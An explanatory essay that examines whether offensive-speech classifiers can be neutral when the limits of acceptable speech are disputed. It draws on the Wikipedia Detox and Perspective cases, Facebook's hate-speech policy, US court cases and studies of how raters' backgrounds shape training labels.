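# Why an automated offensive-speech classifier cannot be neutral when the bounds of acceptable discourse are contested

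## What is an offensive-speech classifier, and what could "neutral" mean?

An offensive-speech classifier is a program that scores a text for how likely it is to count as offensive. Social networks, news sites and discussion forums use the score to remove a post, hide it or send it to a person for review, mainly because there are too many posts for people to judge them all. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) counted 63 million comments from 2004 to 2015 on English Wikipedia's "talk pages", where volunteer editors argue over their changes. That is far more than anyone could afford to pay people to judge. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls automation a permanent feature of how platforms govern speech.

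Classifiers work alongside older and simpler tools. Lists of forbidden words catch innocent words that contain a rude one, and users soon learn to avoid them by changing the spelling. Matching programs compare each upload with a database of known items, which works for a banned video but not for a new sentence. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, in *Algorithmic content moderation*, distinguish both tools from machine-learning classification, in which a program generalises from many examples and can therefore score new text.

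People judge those examples, and they disagree about what is offensive. In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) argued that no classifier can be neutral where the limits of acceptable speech are disputed. They added that even full agreement would not make a classifier neutral, because it applies past judgements to future speech. Both claims depend on how people make a classifier and on which of several meanings "neutral" has.

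### From raters to a removed comment

Wulczyn worked at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and Thain and Dixon worked at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Their project, Wikipedia Detox, is a good one to follow because they published nearly every stage of it, with the numbers.

The team first recruited workers through Crowdflower, a website that farms out small tasks, and asked them whether a comment contained a personal attack or harassment. It tried several wordings of the question and kept the one on which raters agreed most. It also gave each worker ten test questions of its own and dropped anyone who scored below 70 per cent, which removed raters whose idea of an attack differed widely from the team's. Only about 0.9 per cent of a random sample of 37,611 comments were attacks. To give the program more attacks to learn from, the team added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia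 had blocked for personal attacks, and about 17 per cent of those were attacks.

At least ten people judged each comment, and their judgements became its label. If seven out of ten see an attack, a majority label records "attack" and drops the three dissenting judgements, while a share label records 0.7. The choice matters because raters disagreed on most comments. They scored 0.45 on a standard scale of agreement, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Classifiers trained on share labels also performed better, even at predicting the majority label.

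The team then trained a model on the labels. The best version broke each comment into strings of one to five characters, which cope well with creative misspellings of swearwords, and learned which strings go with attacks. It used nothing else, neither the author's history nor the surrounding conversation. Training works by penalty. If *y* is the share of raters who saw an attack and *p* is the model's prediction, the penalty for that comment is

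−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)],

which is smallest when *p* equals *y*. A perfect model, by this measure, reproduces the raters' split exactly. Training contains no other notion of offence for the model to approach.

Suppose an editor posts "Stop reverting my edits, you clown." The model returns a number between 0 and 1, say 0.46, meaning it predicts that 46 per cent of such raters would call the comment an attack. Somebody still has to decide what number is high enough. Wulczyn and colleagues set the threshold at 0.425, so this comment counts as an attack even though the model predicts that most raters would not call it one. They chose 0.425 because the number of comments wrongly flagged at that threshold equals the number of attacks missed, which makes the total number of attacks correct. A newspaper that wants to spare its readers insults, or one that worries about silencing an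 honest critic, has no reason to choose the same threshold.

The last stage is the action. Gorwa and colleagues say the two most common actions are deletion and flagging, which puts the comment in a queue for a human moderator. Some platforms take the milder step of making the post harder to find.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is a text that the classifier flags but the chosen standard allows. A false negative is a text that the classifier misses but the standard forbids. The true positive rate is the share of forbidden texts that the classifier catches, and the false positive rate is the share of permitted texts that it flags. The Wikipedia classifier had a true positive rate of 0.63 and a false positive rate of 0.0034. For 100,000 randomly chosen comments, of which 0.9 per cent are attacks, these rates give the following counts.

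| | Most raters see an attack | Most raters see none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.425 | 567 | 337 | 904 |
| Score below 0.425 | 333 | 98,763 | 99,096 |
| Total | 900 | 99,100 | 100,000 |

With a false positive rate of a third of one per cent, 337 of the 904 flagged comments, more than a third, are ones that most raters would have allowed, because permitted comments outnumber attacks by more than a hundred to one. A higher threshold would reduce that number but let more attacks through. Binns and colleagues point out that the better trade-off depends on why people leave a discussion, since some go because moderators remove too much and others because they keep seeing comments that offend them.

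The table's columns are as much a matter of choice as its rows, because they depend on the rule that a comment is an attack when most of ten raters say so. If three raters were enough, some of the 337 "errors" would become correct detections with no change to the program. Wulczyn and colleagues acknowledged that they knew little about their 4,053 raters, whose idea of a personal attack might differ from that of Wikipedia's own editors, and they ended by asking who defines the truth for the property in question.

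### From Wikipedia to Perspective

The Wikipedia data soon went into Perspective, a public service that Jigsaw launched on 23 February 2017. Its first model grew out of the collaboration with Wikimedia, and approved websites could submit a comment and receive a "toxicity" score. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". *Check Out Alphabet's New Tool to Weed Out the 'Toxic' Abuse* (Roberts, 2017) reports that the *New York Times* and Wikipedia had worked with the tool for months before the launch, and that publishers, or even their readers, could set the threshold. People who tried Perspective soon found odd results. Gorwa and colleagues cite the word "Arabs", which scored 63 per cent toxic, and "I love führer", which scored 3 per cent.

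Perspective API was free and became widely used. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it received 500 million requests a day at its peak, covered 18 languages, and was used or studied in 241 research papers. Many of those papers took its scores as the measure of toxicity, often with an unexplained or even unreported cut-off, such as 0.7.

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites falling demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with moving to another. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can keep studying it after the shutdown. Perspective's most prominent successors are policy-reading classifiers, language models that judge whether a text breaks the written rules supplied with it. One is gpt-oss-safeguard, an open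 model from OpenAI that applies whatever policy its operator writes, according to ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*. Large platforms are moving the same way. Meta now uses language models to give a second opinion on some posts, according to Bernard (2025) in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*.

### Four meanings of "neutral"

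Someone who calls a classifier neutral may only mean that it is accurate against a fixed standard. The Wikipedia classifier did well by this measure, predicting the verdict of ten raters better than the pooled opinion of three other raters did. We call a thermometer neutral in the same sense, which leaves open who chose the standard and why.

Procedural neutrality means applying one rule in the same way to everyone. A program can do this more consistently than a tired moderator, since it gives the same text the same score whoever posts it and at any hour. Perspective had this property because it scored only the text. Hartmann and colleagues treat that as a defect, because a slur that members of a group have reclaimed for use among themselves gets the same score as when an attacker uses it. The scores were also consistent only until the next update. Jigsaw retrained the model without issuing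 version numbers, and when researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts, about 10,000 had moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 had moved the other way.

Neutrality of effect requires instead that the system burden no group or viewpoint more than another. Even an accurate classifier can fail to meet this standard. Google's teaching page *Pinpointing the Bias* recounts that Perspective's toxicity model performed well on its test data, but users then found it wrongly flagging comments that contained identity terms. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Equal treatment can also fail to meet the standard. Facebook once wrote its hate speech rules to treat all racial categories alike. Gorwa and colleagues say those rules ignored how unequally racial discrimination falls and left "sub-categories" such as black children unprotected. They also argue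 that even a perfectly accurate toxicity classifier will affect groups unequally, because it has to favour some definitions of offence over others. That is right wherever groups differ in how they talk or in what offends them, but an unequal burden is not always wrong. A rule against threats, for example, falls most heavily on people who make threats.

The most demanding sense is neutrality between viewpoints, which requires taking no side in the dispute over where the limits lie. On a forum, some members might hold that mocking a religion insults its believers, while others hold that mockery is a fair way to criticise a creed. The operator adopts the first view if its classifier removes the mockery and the second if the classifier leaves it up. The operator would still be taking a side if the classifier were perfectly accurate, treated every user identically, or removed equal numbers of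 posts from the two camps.

### The argument as two claims

Binns and colleagues make their case in one paragraph of their discussion section. They first claim that, in so far as the bounds of acceptable discourse are inherently contestable, "there can be no such thing as a 'neutral' classifier". They call this relatively uncontroversial, and they put "neutral" in quotation marks without defining it.

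Their claim fits the last sense best. Where informed people disagree about the limits for reasons that more facts would not settle, whoever picks the raters, the label rule and the threshold picks a side. They cannot mean that accuracy is impossible, because their own method measures a classifier against each rater group's labels separately, which makes sense only if accuracy against a given standard is well defined. Nothing in the paragraph denies that a program can treat every user alike. They address neutrality of effect separately, saying that no formula can fix how far a classifier must reflect different viewpoints to count as fair. Because the claim applies only where the limits are contested, it does not cover speech that nobody seriously defends.

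The second claim is that even in a politically uniform community that broadly agreed about every training example, an automated system would still use past judgments to constrain future speech. The public sphere is the places and practices through which people discuss common affairs and form opinions. To be healthy, it must be able to change, sometimes prohibiting speech it used to accept and sometimes relaxing a prohibition.

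Part of this claim is about how the model is trained, and it follows from the penalty formula. Training pulls the model's prediction towards the share of raters who objected when asked, not the share of those same raters who would object ten years later. Conversation AI, the research initiative behind Perspective, described its first toxicity model as scoring a text by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic. The other part is a value judgement about what public discussion needs, which no fact about training could establish.

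The second claim concerns norm change, in which people come to judge the same words, in the same sense, differently from before. This is easily confused with language change, in which the vocabulary changes. For example, when Roberts tried Perspective in its first week, "nice work, libtard" scored 4 per cent. The insult was new to the program, but the people who used it knew it was an insult, and a model could learn the word from new examples without anyone changing their mind about insults.

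Either claim could be true without the other. A platform that collected new labels every month would weaken the second claim but not the first, since it would still have to decide whose labels to collect. A small community of like-minded people might avoid the first problem but still be bound by its views from five years ago. The 2017 experiment, which compared classifiers trained on men's and on women's judgements, bears on the first claim. For the second, Binns and colleagues offer no measurements, only reasoning from how training works and a view of what a public sphere is for.

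## Does it follow from disagreement about acceptable speech that no classifier is neutral?

Binns and colleagues get from "contestable" to "not neutral" in a single sentence. Written out in full, their argument has four premises.

1. For some texts, informed and reasonable people disagree about whether the text is acceptable, and more facts would not settle the matter.
2. An operator that runs a classifier must do something with every text, even if that is only to leave it up.
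3. On a disputed text, whatever the operator does agrees with some of these people and goes against others.
4. No standard for deciding disputed texts stands outside the dispute. Any standard that settles them is one that some of the disputants can reasonably reject.

If all four are true, nobody can run a classifier over disputed texts and stay neutral between viewpoints.

The operator also takes a position when it chooses a milder action than removal. If the forum whose members disagree about mocking religion hides such posts behind a warning, neither the members who wanted the posts removed nor those who wanted them left alone get what they wanted, and the warning is itself a third position on how to treat the posts. Tossing a coin for each disputed post would give both camps an equal chance, but neither camp believes that half the mockery should be removed, and somebody would still have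 to decide which posts are disputed. The argument applies more to the operator's use of a score than to the score itself. Predicting that 46 per cent of certain raters would object to a comment doesn't commit anyone to a view about the comment, just as an opinion poll doesn't, but the operator takes a position by acting on the prediction.

The argument depends on the premise that no standard stands outside the dispute. A referee who awards a penalty helps one team and hurts the other, but we still call a good referee neutral because both teams accepted the rules before the match. If people who disagree about speech had all accepted some higher set of rules, a classifier that applied those rules faithfully would be neutral in the same sense, even if every decision disappointed someone. The replies to Binns and colleagues are best read as proposals for what those rules might be.

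### Contested, confused or arbitrary

The philosopher W. B. Gallie gave the best-known account of disputes that continue through argument but are never settled by it. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), he imagined a championship in a game something like skittles, with no points or judges. Every team bowls, but one cares most about speed, another about direction, and another about swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they sincerely think it plays best, and they keep trying to win over everyone else. No general principle could decide between them. Gallie thought people argue about art, democracy and social justice in much the same way.

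On Gallie's account, people use an essentially contested concept to credit someone with a valued achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can reasonably rank differently, and it can change unpredictably with circumstances. Each party knows that others contest its use of the word and has some grasp of their criteria. Gallie added two conditions to distinguish such concepts from merely confused ones. All parties must acknowledge the authority of a common model, such as an admired tradition, and it must be plausible that their rivalry helps to sustain or develop what that model achieved.

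"Offensive" fails the test immediately because calling a remark offensive condemns it. "Civil discussion" fits better because it is an achievement that combines courtesy, frankness and openness to newcomers, which people rank differently. A long-standing community such as Wikipedia's editors might share a model of it, but it is much harder to name one that all the users of a global platform acknowledge.

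People who argue about "offensive" may also simply be confused. One may mean that a remark hurts its readers, another that it breaks the rules of good manners, and another that it demeans a group. Clear definitions, such as Jigsaw's for "toxic", would clear up that confusion. But the operator would still have to choose which of the three kinds of remark to remove, and people would still disagree about that choice. The argument therefore depends only on Gallie's more general point that an endless dispute can still be "sustained by perfectly respectable arguments and evidence", whether or not "offensive" meets his conditions.

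The same point shows why contested does not mean arbitrary. Gallie observed that an argument can have force even for people it does not convert, and that it can give someone who is wavering a good reason to change sides. A forum member who defends religious mockery might learn that most of it targets one small congregation, whose members have stopped posting. He may keep his opinion and still see that this counts against it. An operator can therefore have better or worse reasons for its standard. It can also be plainly wrong, for example if it treats "I am a gay man" as toxic, since nobody has a respectable argument for doing so.

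Almost everyone condemns direct threats of violence, and an operator that removes them overrides no view that people seriously defend. But people who agree that threats should be removed may still want different thresholds, and they may disagree about what counts as a threat. In November 2021, The Washington Post reported on a set of posts that Facebook had shown to its users. One suggested that the only humanitarian help the border needed was a few hundred machine-gun turrets. A reader could take that as incitement, a brutal joke or an opinion about immigration.

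### One rule for everyone: Facebook's "race-blind" policy

The most familiar idea of fairness is to apply the same rule to everyone. The same investigation, based on internal company documents, found that Facebook relied on this idea and treated contempt for white people and contempt for black people alike.

In 2019 Facebook's researchers asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech. Of the ten that users rated worst, five attacked black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. The researchers expected objections from executives, so they also visited white conservatives in Southern states, who gave much the same answers. Yet Facebook's software was mostly finding statements of contempt, inferiority or disgust about white people and men. In an April 2020 document, staff estimated that these made up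 roughly 90 per cent of the hate speech subject to removal, although the period this figure covers is unclear.

The race-blind rule was only one cause of the inequality. Facebook had also stopped the software from deleting many slurs automatically, because the software could not tell an attack from friendly use within a group. The software was also better at finding common, milder remarks such as "men are pigs" than rarer and crueller ones. The case is good evidence that a rule that ignores the target can have very unequal effects, but the documents do not show how much of the inequality the rule caused.

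The researchers proposed that the software automatically delete hate speech against only five groups: black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people of mixed race. It would still delete direct threats against anyone, and users could still report other posts for human review. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global public policy, and other executives rejected most of this plan in early 2020. According to people familiar with the debate, they feared it would favor some vulnerable groups over others. For example, it would have ended automatic deletion of hate speech against women and Mexicans. Axios' *Facebook sidelined hate speech study* (2021) describes the decision as keeping to a "politically neutral" stance. A Facebook spokesman told the Post that the full plan would have meant fewer automated removals of hate speech.

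The executives did agree to stop the software from automatically removing attacks on white people, men and Americans. *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020) had described the project as a reversal of the race-blind practice. Given what the executives turned down, it was a partial reversal that applied to automatic deletions.

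In January 2025 Facebook's parent company, Meta, rewrote the policy, renamed it "Hateful Conduct" and allowed some claims about gender and sexual orientation that it had previously banned. It also announced that its automated systems would focus on illegal and severe content, and that it would rely on user reports for lesser breaches. The written policy still applies the same rule to everyone, since it protects people on grounds such as race, religion and sex without naming particular races or religions. It is unclear whether the software still applies the 2020 exemptions.

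A uniform rule lets users predict what is forbidden and stops moderators from making exceptions for friends. But somebody must first decide which cases count as the same. Deciding whether an insult to men and an insult to black people are the same offence requires a judgment about whether the target's history and position matter. Each side in the Facebook dispute accused the other of bias. Executives thought the researchers' plan would introduce bias, while David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law told the Post that Facebook had been biased when its software protected white users more than black users.

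In the survey, white conservatives and other users largely agreed about which posts were worst. But people at the company disagreed about whether to use that ranking to decide whom the software protects, and a better measurement of harm could not have settled that.

### Neutral reasons instead of neutral effects

In a similar, decades-old debate in political philosophy, many liberals hold that a government should be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life, and critics reply that no law affects all ways of life equally. Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, answered that liberals need only neutral justification, not neutral consequences. A policy has neutral consequences if it helps or hinders every way of life equally, and a neutral justification if the government can defend it without ranking one way of life above another. Freedom of association,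 for instance, makes it harder for an unpopular sect to keep its members, but a government can defend that freedom without calling the sect worthless.

A platform could defend its classifier in the same way. It might remove insults because they drive people out of discussions, whatever the insulted person believes, and not because believers are right and mockers wrong. On that reasoning, the operator could not remove an opinion just because its staff find it false or wicked, and it could give the people it rules against an explanation that does not depend on their being bad people.

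A neutral reason for a policy does not guarantee even-handed treatment. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, considers a government that gives one church official status. Its legislators have no opinion about whether the church's teaching is true, but expect that favouring the majority's religion will make the state look more legitimate. The policy is plainly not neutral between religions, even though the reason for it is. Similarly, a platform might remove mockery of only the majority religion because losing offended members of the majority would reduce its advertising revenue the most.

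Patten himself proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires policies to be equally accommodating whatever their results. A town that opens a field to any team sport treats softball and cricket players equally, even if too few people want to play cricket to hold a match. If it taxed the goods used in one way of life at 15 per cent and those used in another at 25 per cent, it would treat them unequally. We can compare tax rates, but people disagree about what to compare in moderation. A platform might give equal treatment to the same words, or to words that do equal harm, and this choice divided Facebook.

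Patten calls neutrality a "downstream" value, which means that a government should be neutral because of some further commitment that is not itself neutral. For Patten, that commitment is to giving everyone a fair chance to live by their own ideas. So the government owes no neutrality to ideas that would deny others the same chance, and other important aims can sometimes override its duty to be neutral.

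A classifier's claim to neutrality is most defensible when its operator announces a value, such as letting everyone take part, and then favours no view compatible with it. Users who share that value could fairly call the operator neutral, but users who rank plain speaking above participation could not. Because those users were part of the original disagreement about acceptable speech, announcing a value narrows the dispute but doesn't settle it.

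### Human rights law as a common baseline

International human rights law seems more promising, because governments with very different politics negotiated it and most of them have accepted it. Its main text on speech is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty. Under Article 19, a state may restrict expression only by law, and only where necessary to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. Article 20 requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence.

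A platform that borrowed these tests would have to publish its rules in advance, name the purpose of each removal and choose the mildest measure that works. It could no longer remove a post merely because the platform's owner disliked it. The treaty can also decide some disputed cases. In 2011 the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, concluded that bans on showing disrespect for a religion are incompatible with it, except where the speech amounts to the incitement covered by Article 20.

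That conclusion settles the forum's dispute over religious mockery in the mockers' favour. A believer who wants the mockery removed may not accept the principle behind it, so the baseline is itself a position in the dispute, though one with unusually wide support. Governments also disagree about what the baseline requires. The United States ratified the covenant on condition that Article 20 would not oblige it to restrict speech that its own constitution protects. People can also disagree about how words such as "necessary", "morals" and "hostility" apply in particular cases.

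The Committee reads Article 19 of the treaty as protecting even deeply offensive expression, so a state may not punish a remark simply for being offensive. That does not settle whether a gardening forum or a newspaper should host the remark, which is the question an offensive-speech classifier helps to decide.

### Leaving everything up

An operator might try to avoid the problem by removing nothing. There would be no false positives, and no moderator would impose a personal idea of offence on anyone. This is a good policy for a telephone company, since the people on a call have chosen to speak to each other and nobody else has to listen.

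A public forum is different, because leaving a post up is one of the outcomes that its members are arguing about. A policy of removing nothing would give those who defend religious mockery what they asked for. It would also affect who stays, since offensive comments drive some people away. Malkia Cyril, who ran two Black Lives Matter pages on Facebook in 2016, told the Post that she gave them up after relentless harassment, including death threats. Facebook did moderate its pages, so her experience is not a test of such a policy, but it shows how speech that stays up can silence other speakers. Facebook's research later found that black users were leaving, although it also found that younger ones were drawn to TikTok.

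Hardly anyone wants a platform to leave death threats up. But to remove them, the operator has to define a threat, and the people who disagree about the machine-gun turrets will disagree about that definition too.

### When governments demand neutrality

Texas turned a version of this policy into law in 2021 with H.B. 20, which forbids social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States to block, ban or otherwise restrict people because of their viewpoint. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case: NetChoice LLC v. Paxton* describes how two trade associations challenged the law. A district judge blocked the rule in December 2021. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, sided with the state and compared platforms to conduits that carry other people's messages rather than newspapers that select them.

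In July 2024 the Supreme Court set that judgment aside in *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided together with a challenge to a similar Florida law. It sent both cases back without striking down either law, because the lower courts had not examined the full range of situations the laws covered. But the majority also found that the First Amendment protects platforms' own expression when they select and arrange posts for their main feeds. *Litigation to Protect Online Speech*, from CCIA, one of the trade associations, quotes Justice Elena Kagan's statement that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance "its own vision of ideological balance".

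Neither case is over. The Texas case returned to the district court and was still open at the end of November 2025. Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge in the Florida case refused to decide it without a trial. The other plaintiff, NetChoice, says the Supreme Court left the orders blocking the two laws in place.

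These rulings are consistent with Binns and colleagues' argument. The Supreme Court protects moderation because moderation expresses a point of view, and the majority wrote that platforms' standards contain many judgements about which viewpoints "are not worthy of promotion". Judge Robert Hinkle rejected Florida's argument that algorithms make the decisions without human involvement, because people adopt the standards and build the algorithms that apply them.

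President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only language models that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. The order does not regulate social media, but it shows how hard it is to define neutrality without taking a side. It lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the ideas that make up the forbidden dogma, and Americans disagree about whether those ideas describe the world accurately. Facebook's researchers relied on a related idea when they argued that attacks on some groups deserve more attention than attacks on others.

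The order remains in force, and agencies are still putting it into practice. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the neutrality requirement but drops the words "such as DEI". It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and it lapses in December 2027 unless the director extends it. Agencies may also ask sellers what kinds of output their content filters block, so the rule can also affect moderation tools.

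The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has since written AI terms for its contracts. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and others objected to parts of a draft, including its "unbiased AI principles". The agency issued the final language ahead of formal rulemaking, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Robles (2026) writes in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that it took effect on 19 October 2026. The Defense Department sent its own instructions to its purchasing officials that same month, Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

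One provision of the order lets sellers meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing the ideological judgements in their models, for example by sharing the standing instructions that a model receives or the results of its evaluations. Sellers can do this even if their models are not neutral.

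## Whose judgements do the training labels record?

Because raters disagree, the label that a comment ends up with can depend on how many of them came from each camp.

### Ten raters and two comments

Suppose a forum asks ten people, seven from group A and three from group B, to judge two comments. The raters from group A object only to comment 1, and those from group B object only to comment 2. The forum follows the majority, so it removes comment 1 and keeps comment 2. If it had recruited three people from group A and seven from group B, it would have kept comment 1 and removed comment 2, even though the comments, the question and the software were the same.

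With five raters from each group, each of the two comments receives five objections out of ten, and the forum's rule for ties decides what happens to both. The number of objections needed to label a comment offensive therefore matters as much as the choice of raters.

| Raters | Objections needed for removal | Comment 1 | Comment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 from A, 3 from B | more than 50% | removed | kept |
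| 3 from A, 7 from B | more than 50% | kept | removed |
| 5 from A, 5 from B | more than 50% | kept | kept |
| 5 from A, 5 from B | 50% or more | removed | removed |
| 7 from A, 3 from B | more than 25% | removed | removed |
| 7 from A, 3 from B | more than 75% | kept | kept |

If *a* is the share of raters from group A and *t* is the threshold, the forum removes comment 1 when *a* > *t* and comment 2 when 1 − *a* > *t*. When *t* is between the two groups' shares, only the larger group can get anything removed. Training on shares instead of majority votes doesn't avoid this, because the forum still has to pick *t*.

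The thresholds of 25 and 75 per cent both treat the two groups alike. At 25 per cent each group loses a comment it found harmless, and at 75 per cent each has to put up with a comment it objects to. But people also disagree about whether a forum should err towards removing too much or too little, and choosing either threshold means taking a side in that disagreement.

The right mix of raters is also not obvious. It could match the forum's members, the general public or the people whom a comment insults. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* that what matters in detecting hate speech is whether a statement offends the group it targets, which may be a small fraction of the raters. If comment 2 insulted group B, the majority vote would have kept a comment that offended all of its targets. But if the targets made the final decision, a politician's supporters could veto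 mockery of themselves.

Operators often cannot tell what mix of raters produced their labels. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, gave no information about who the raters were. Only three reported the raters' political leanings. Simple majority votes settled the labels in 48 datasets, and the makers of nine threw out examples on which raters disagreed. A classifier trained on one of those nine learns only from examples on which raters agreed, but it will still score disputed ones.

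### The 2017 experiment

Real groups disagree less neatly than A and B. Binns and colleagues measured how much men and women differed in their judgements of toxicity, and whether the difference carried over into a classifier. They used the Wikipedia Detox project's labels for about 100,000 comments, each rated by ten workers on a five-point scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy contribution". Of these workers, 55.6 per cent were men and 28.6 per cent were women, and the rest gave another answer or none. The team chose to compare men with women because the data included gender and both groups were large, but it cautioned that gender "will rarely be the prime grouping of interest".

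The team kept only comments rated by at least one man and one woman. To build a "male" training set, it drew ten ratings at random from each comment's male raters and averaged them. The same man's rating could be drawn more than once. The team made ten male sets this way, ten female sets and ten balanced ones, and trained a classifier on each. The 30 classifiers were simple models that learned which single words and pairs of words go with toxic ratings. The team then tested all of them on new comments, using men's, women's and balanced labels in turn as the correct answers.

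Women agreed with each other slightly less than men did. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, was .468 for women and .494 for men. Women also gave slightly lower toxicity scores, by 0.043 on average.

| Training labels | Tested on women's labels | Tested on men's labels | Tested on balanced labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's | 0.427 | 0.467 | 0.453 |
| Men's | 0.420 | 0.464 | 0.448 |
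| Balanced | 0.452 | 0.498 | 0.546 |

The true positive rate depended more on who labelled the test comments than on who labelled the training comments. Changing the test labels from women's to men's raised it by 0.040 for classifiers trained on women's labels and by 0.044 for those trained on men's. Changing the training labels moved it by 0.007 at most. The classifiers trained on women's labels matched men's judgements better than women's, and matched men's judgements marginally better than the classifiers trained on men's labels did. The experiment therefore gives little sign that a classifier reproduces the norms of the gender whose labels it was trained on.

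Even the gap between the test sets may not reflect a difference in norms. Ten raters would typically include about three women and five or six men. Ten draws from three women repeat the same few opinions, so their average is less stable than the men's and harder for any classifier to match. The lower agreement among women would have the same effect.

Binns and colleagues suggested that classifiers trained on women's labels and those trained on men's labels could both be called unfair to women because they produced "more false positives" on women's judgements, meaning that they flagged more speech that women did not find offensive. Their own table shows more clearly that the classifiers missed more of what women collectively found toxic than of what men did. Classifiers trained on women's labels missed 57.3 per cent of the comments that women's labels marked as toxic, but 53.3 per cent of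 those that men's labels marked. Their false positive rates were almost equal, at 2.7 per cent on women's labels and 2.6 per cent on men's. For classifiers trained on men's labels, the rates were 2.5 and 2.2 per cent. Even a small difference can add up when most comments are harmless, but the team reported no disparity in these rates.

The balanced classifiers had the highest true positive rates on all three test sets. They also flagged more harmless comments, between 3.0 and 4.7 per cent, so part of their advantage came from being stricter.

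The claim that no classifier can be neutral is based on an argument, not on these numbers. It would still hold if men and women had given identical ratings, provided that some other people disagreed about what is acceptable. A much larger gap between men and women would not have proved it, because raters can also differ when some of them have misunderstood a comment. The experiment offers a way to look for the kind of bias that the argument describes.

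### Raters' beliefs

Later researchers asked what, besides gender, might explain why raters disagree. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had 641 Americans rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism and then answer questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against black people, mostly without crude language. One read, "Where is white history month?"

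Beliefs predicted the ratings of these posts better than race or gender did. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, rated the posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.574). Scores on this scale account for about a third of the variation between raters. Conservatives also rated the posts as less racist (−0.441), while people who thought hate speech does serious harm rated them as more racist (0.528). Black and white raters differed less, and both found the posts offensive, with average scores of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5.

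Conservative raters found posts with swearwords more offensive than liberal raters did, although the correlation was a modest 0.171. In a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, conservative raters also gave higher offensiveness and racism ratings to posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among, though not limited to, black Americans. The two groups objected to different things, so a pool dominated by either would be strict about some posts and lenient about others.

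In what they called a pilot, Sap and colleagues also compared these ratings with Perspective's scores. On posts prejudiced against black people, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. Both correlations are weak, the difference between them narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Perspective was built to predict toxicity, not racism.

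Newer studies confirm that raters' backgrounds matter, but they also suggest that majorities do not always overlook harm to minorities. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared ratings from members of the group that a text targets with ratings from people outside it. Outsiders saw less harm in content about some groups, but they gave higher toxicity ratings than insiders to content about black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, possibly because Americans have become especially alert to prejudice against these groups. A forum that deferred to the targeted group would therefore sometimes remove less content.

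The effect of raters' politics isn't constant either. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) examined posts about American elections and found that conservative raters applied the hate-speech label more often than others. The association between ideology and the label was small, at 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) re-analysed four datasets to see whether disagreement between raters could be traced to the groups they belong to. They used a measure of polarisation, which is high when ratings cluster around two separate points on the scale instead of one. If men's ratings of a comment cluster at one end and women's at the other, the ratings are polarised overall but not within either group. Gender and race each helped to explain the polarisation in several of the datasets.

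The effects were mostly small. On a scale from −1 to 1, only four of the 21 statistically significant values were further than 0.2 from zero. The largest, 0.53 for transgender raters, was based on 31 ratings. The value for African American raters was slightly negative in one dataset and slightly positive in another by the same makers. The difference matters because one sign means that a group disagrees with everyone else, while the other means that its members disagree among themselves.

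Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also tried every way of grouping the raters in the two datasets with about five ratings per comment. Some comments remained polarised within every grouping, so no characteristic of those raters, recorded or not, could explain the split. They calculated that 20 raters per comment are enough for a reasonably reliable analysis. Most datasets have far fewer, and the 2017 data has only about three women per comment. An operator that balances its raters by gender and race will therefore capture only some of the disagreement.

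### Dialect

Some disagreements between raters come from misunderstanding. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) gave the example of Perspective scoring "I saw him yesterday" as 6 per cent toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday" as 95 per cent, although the two sentences mean the same harmless thing to speakers of African American English.

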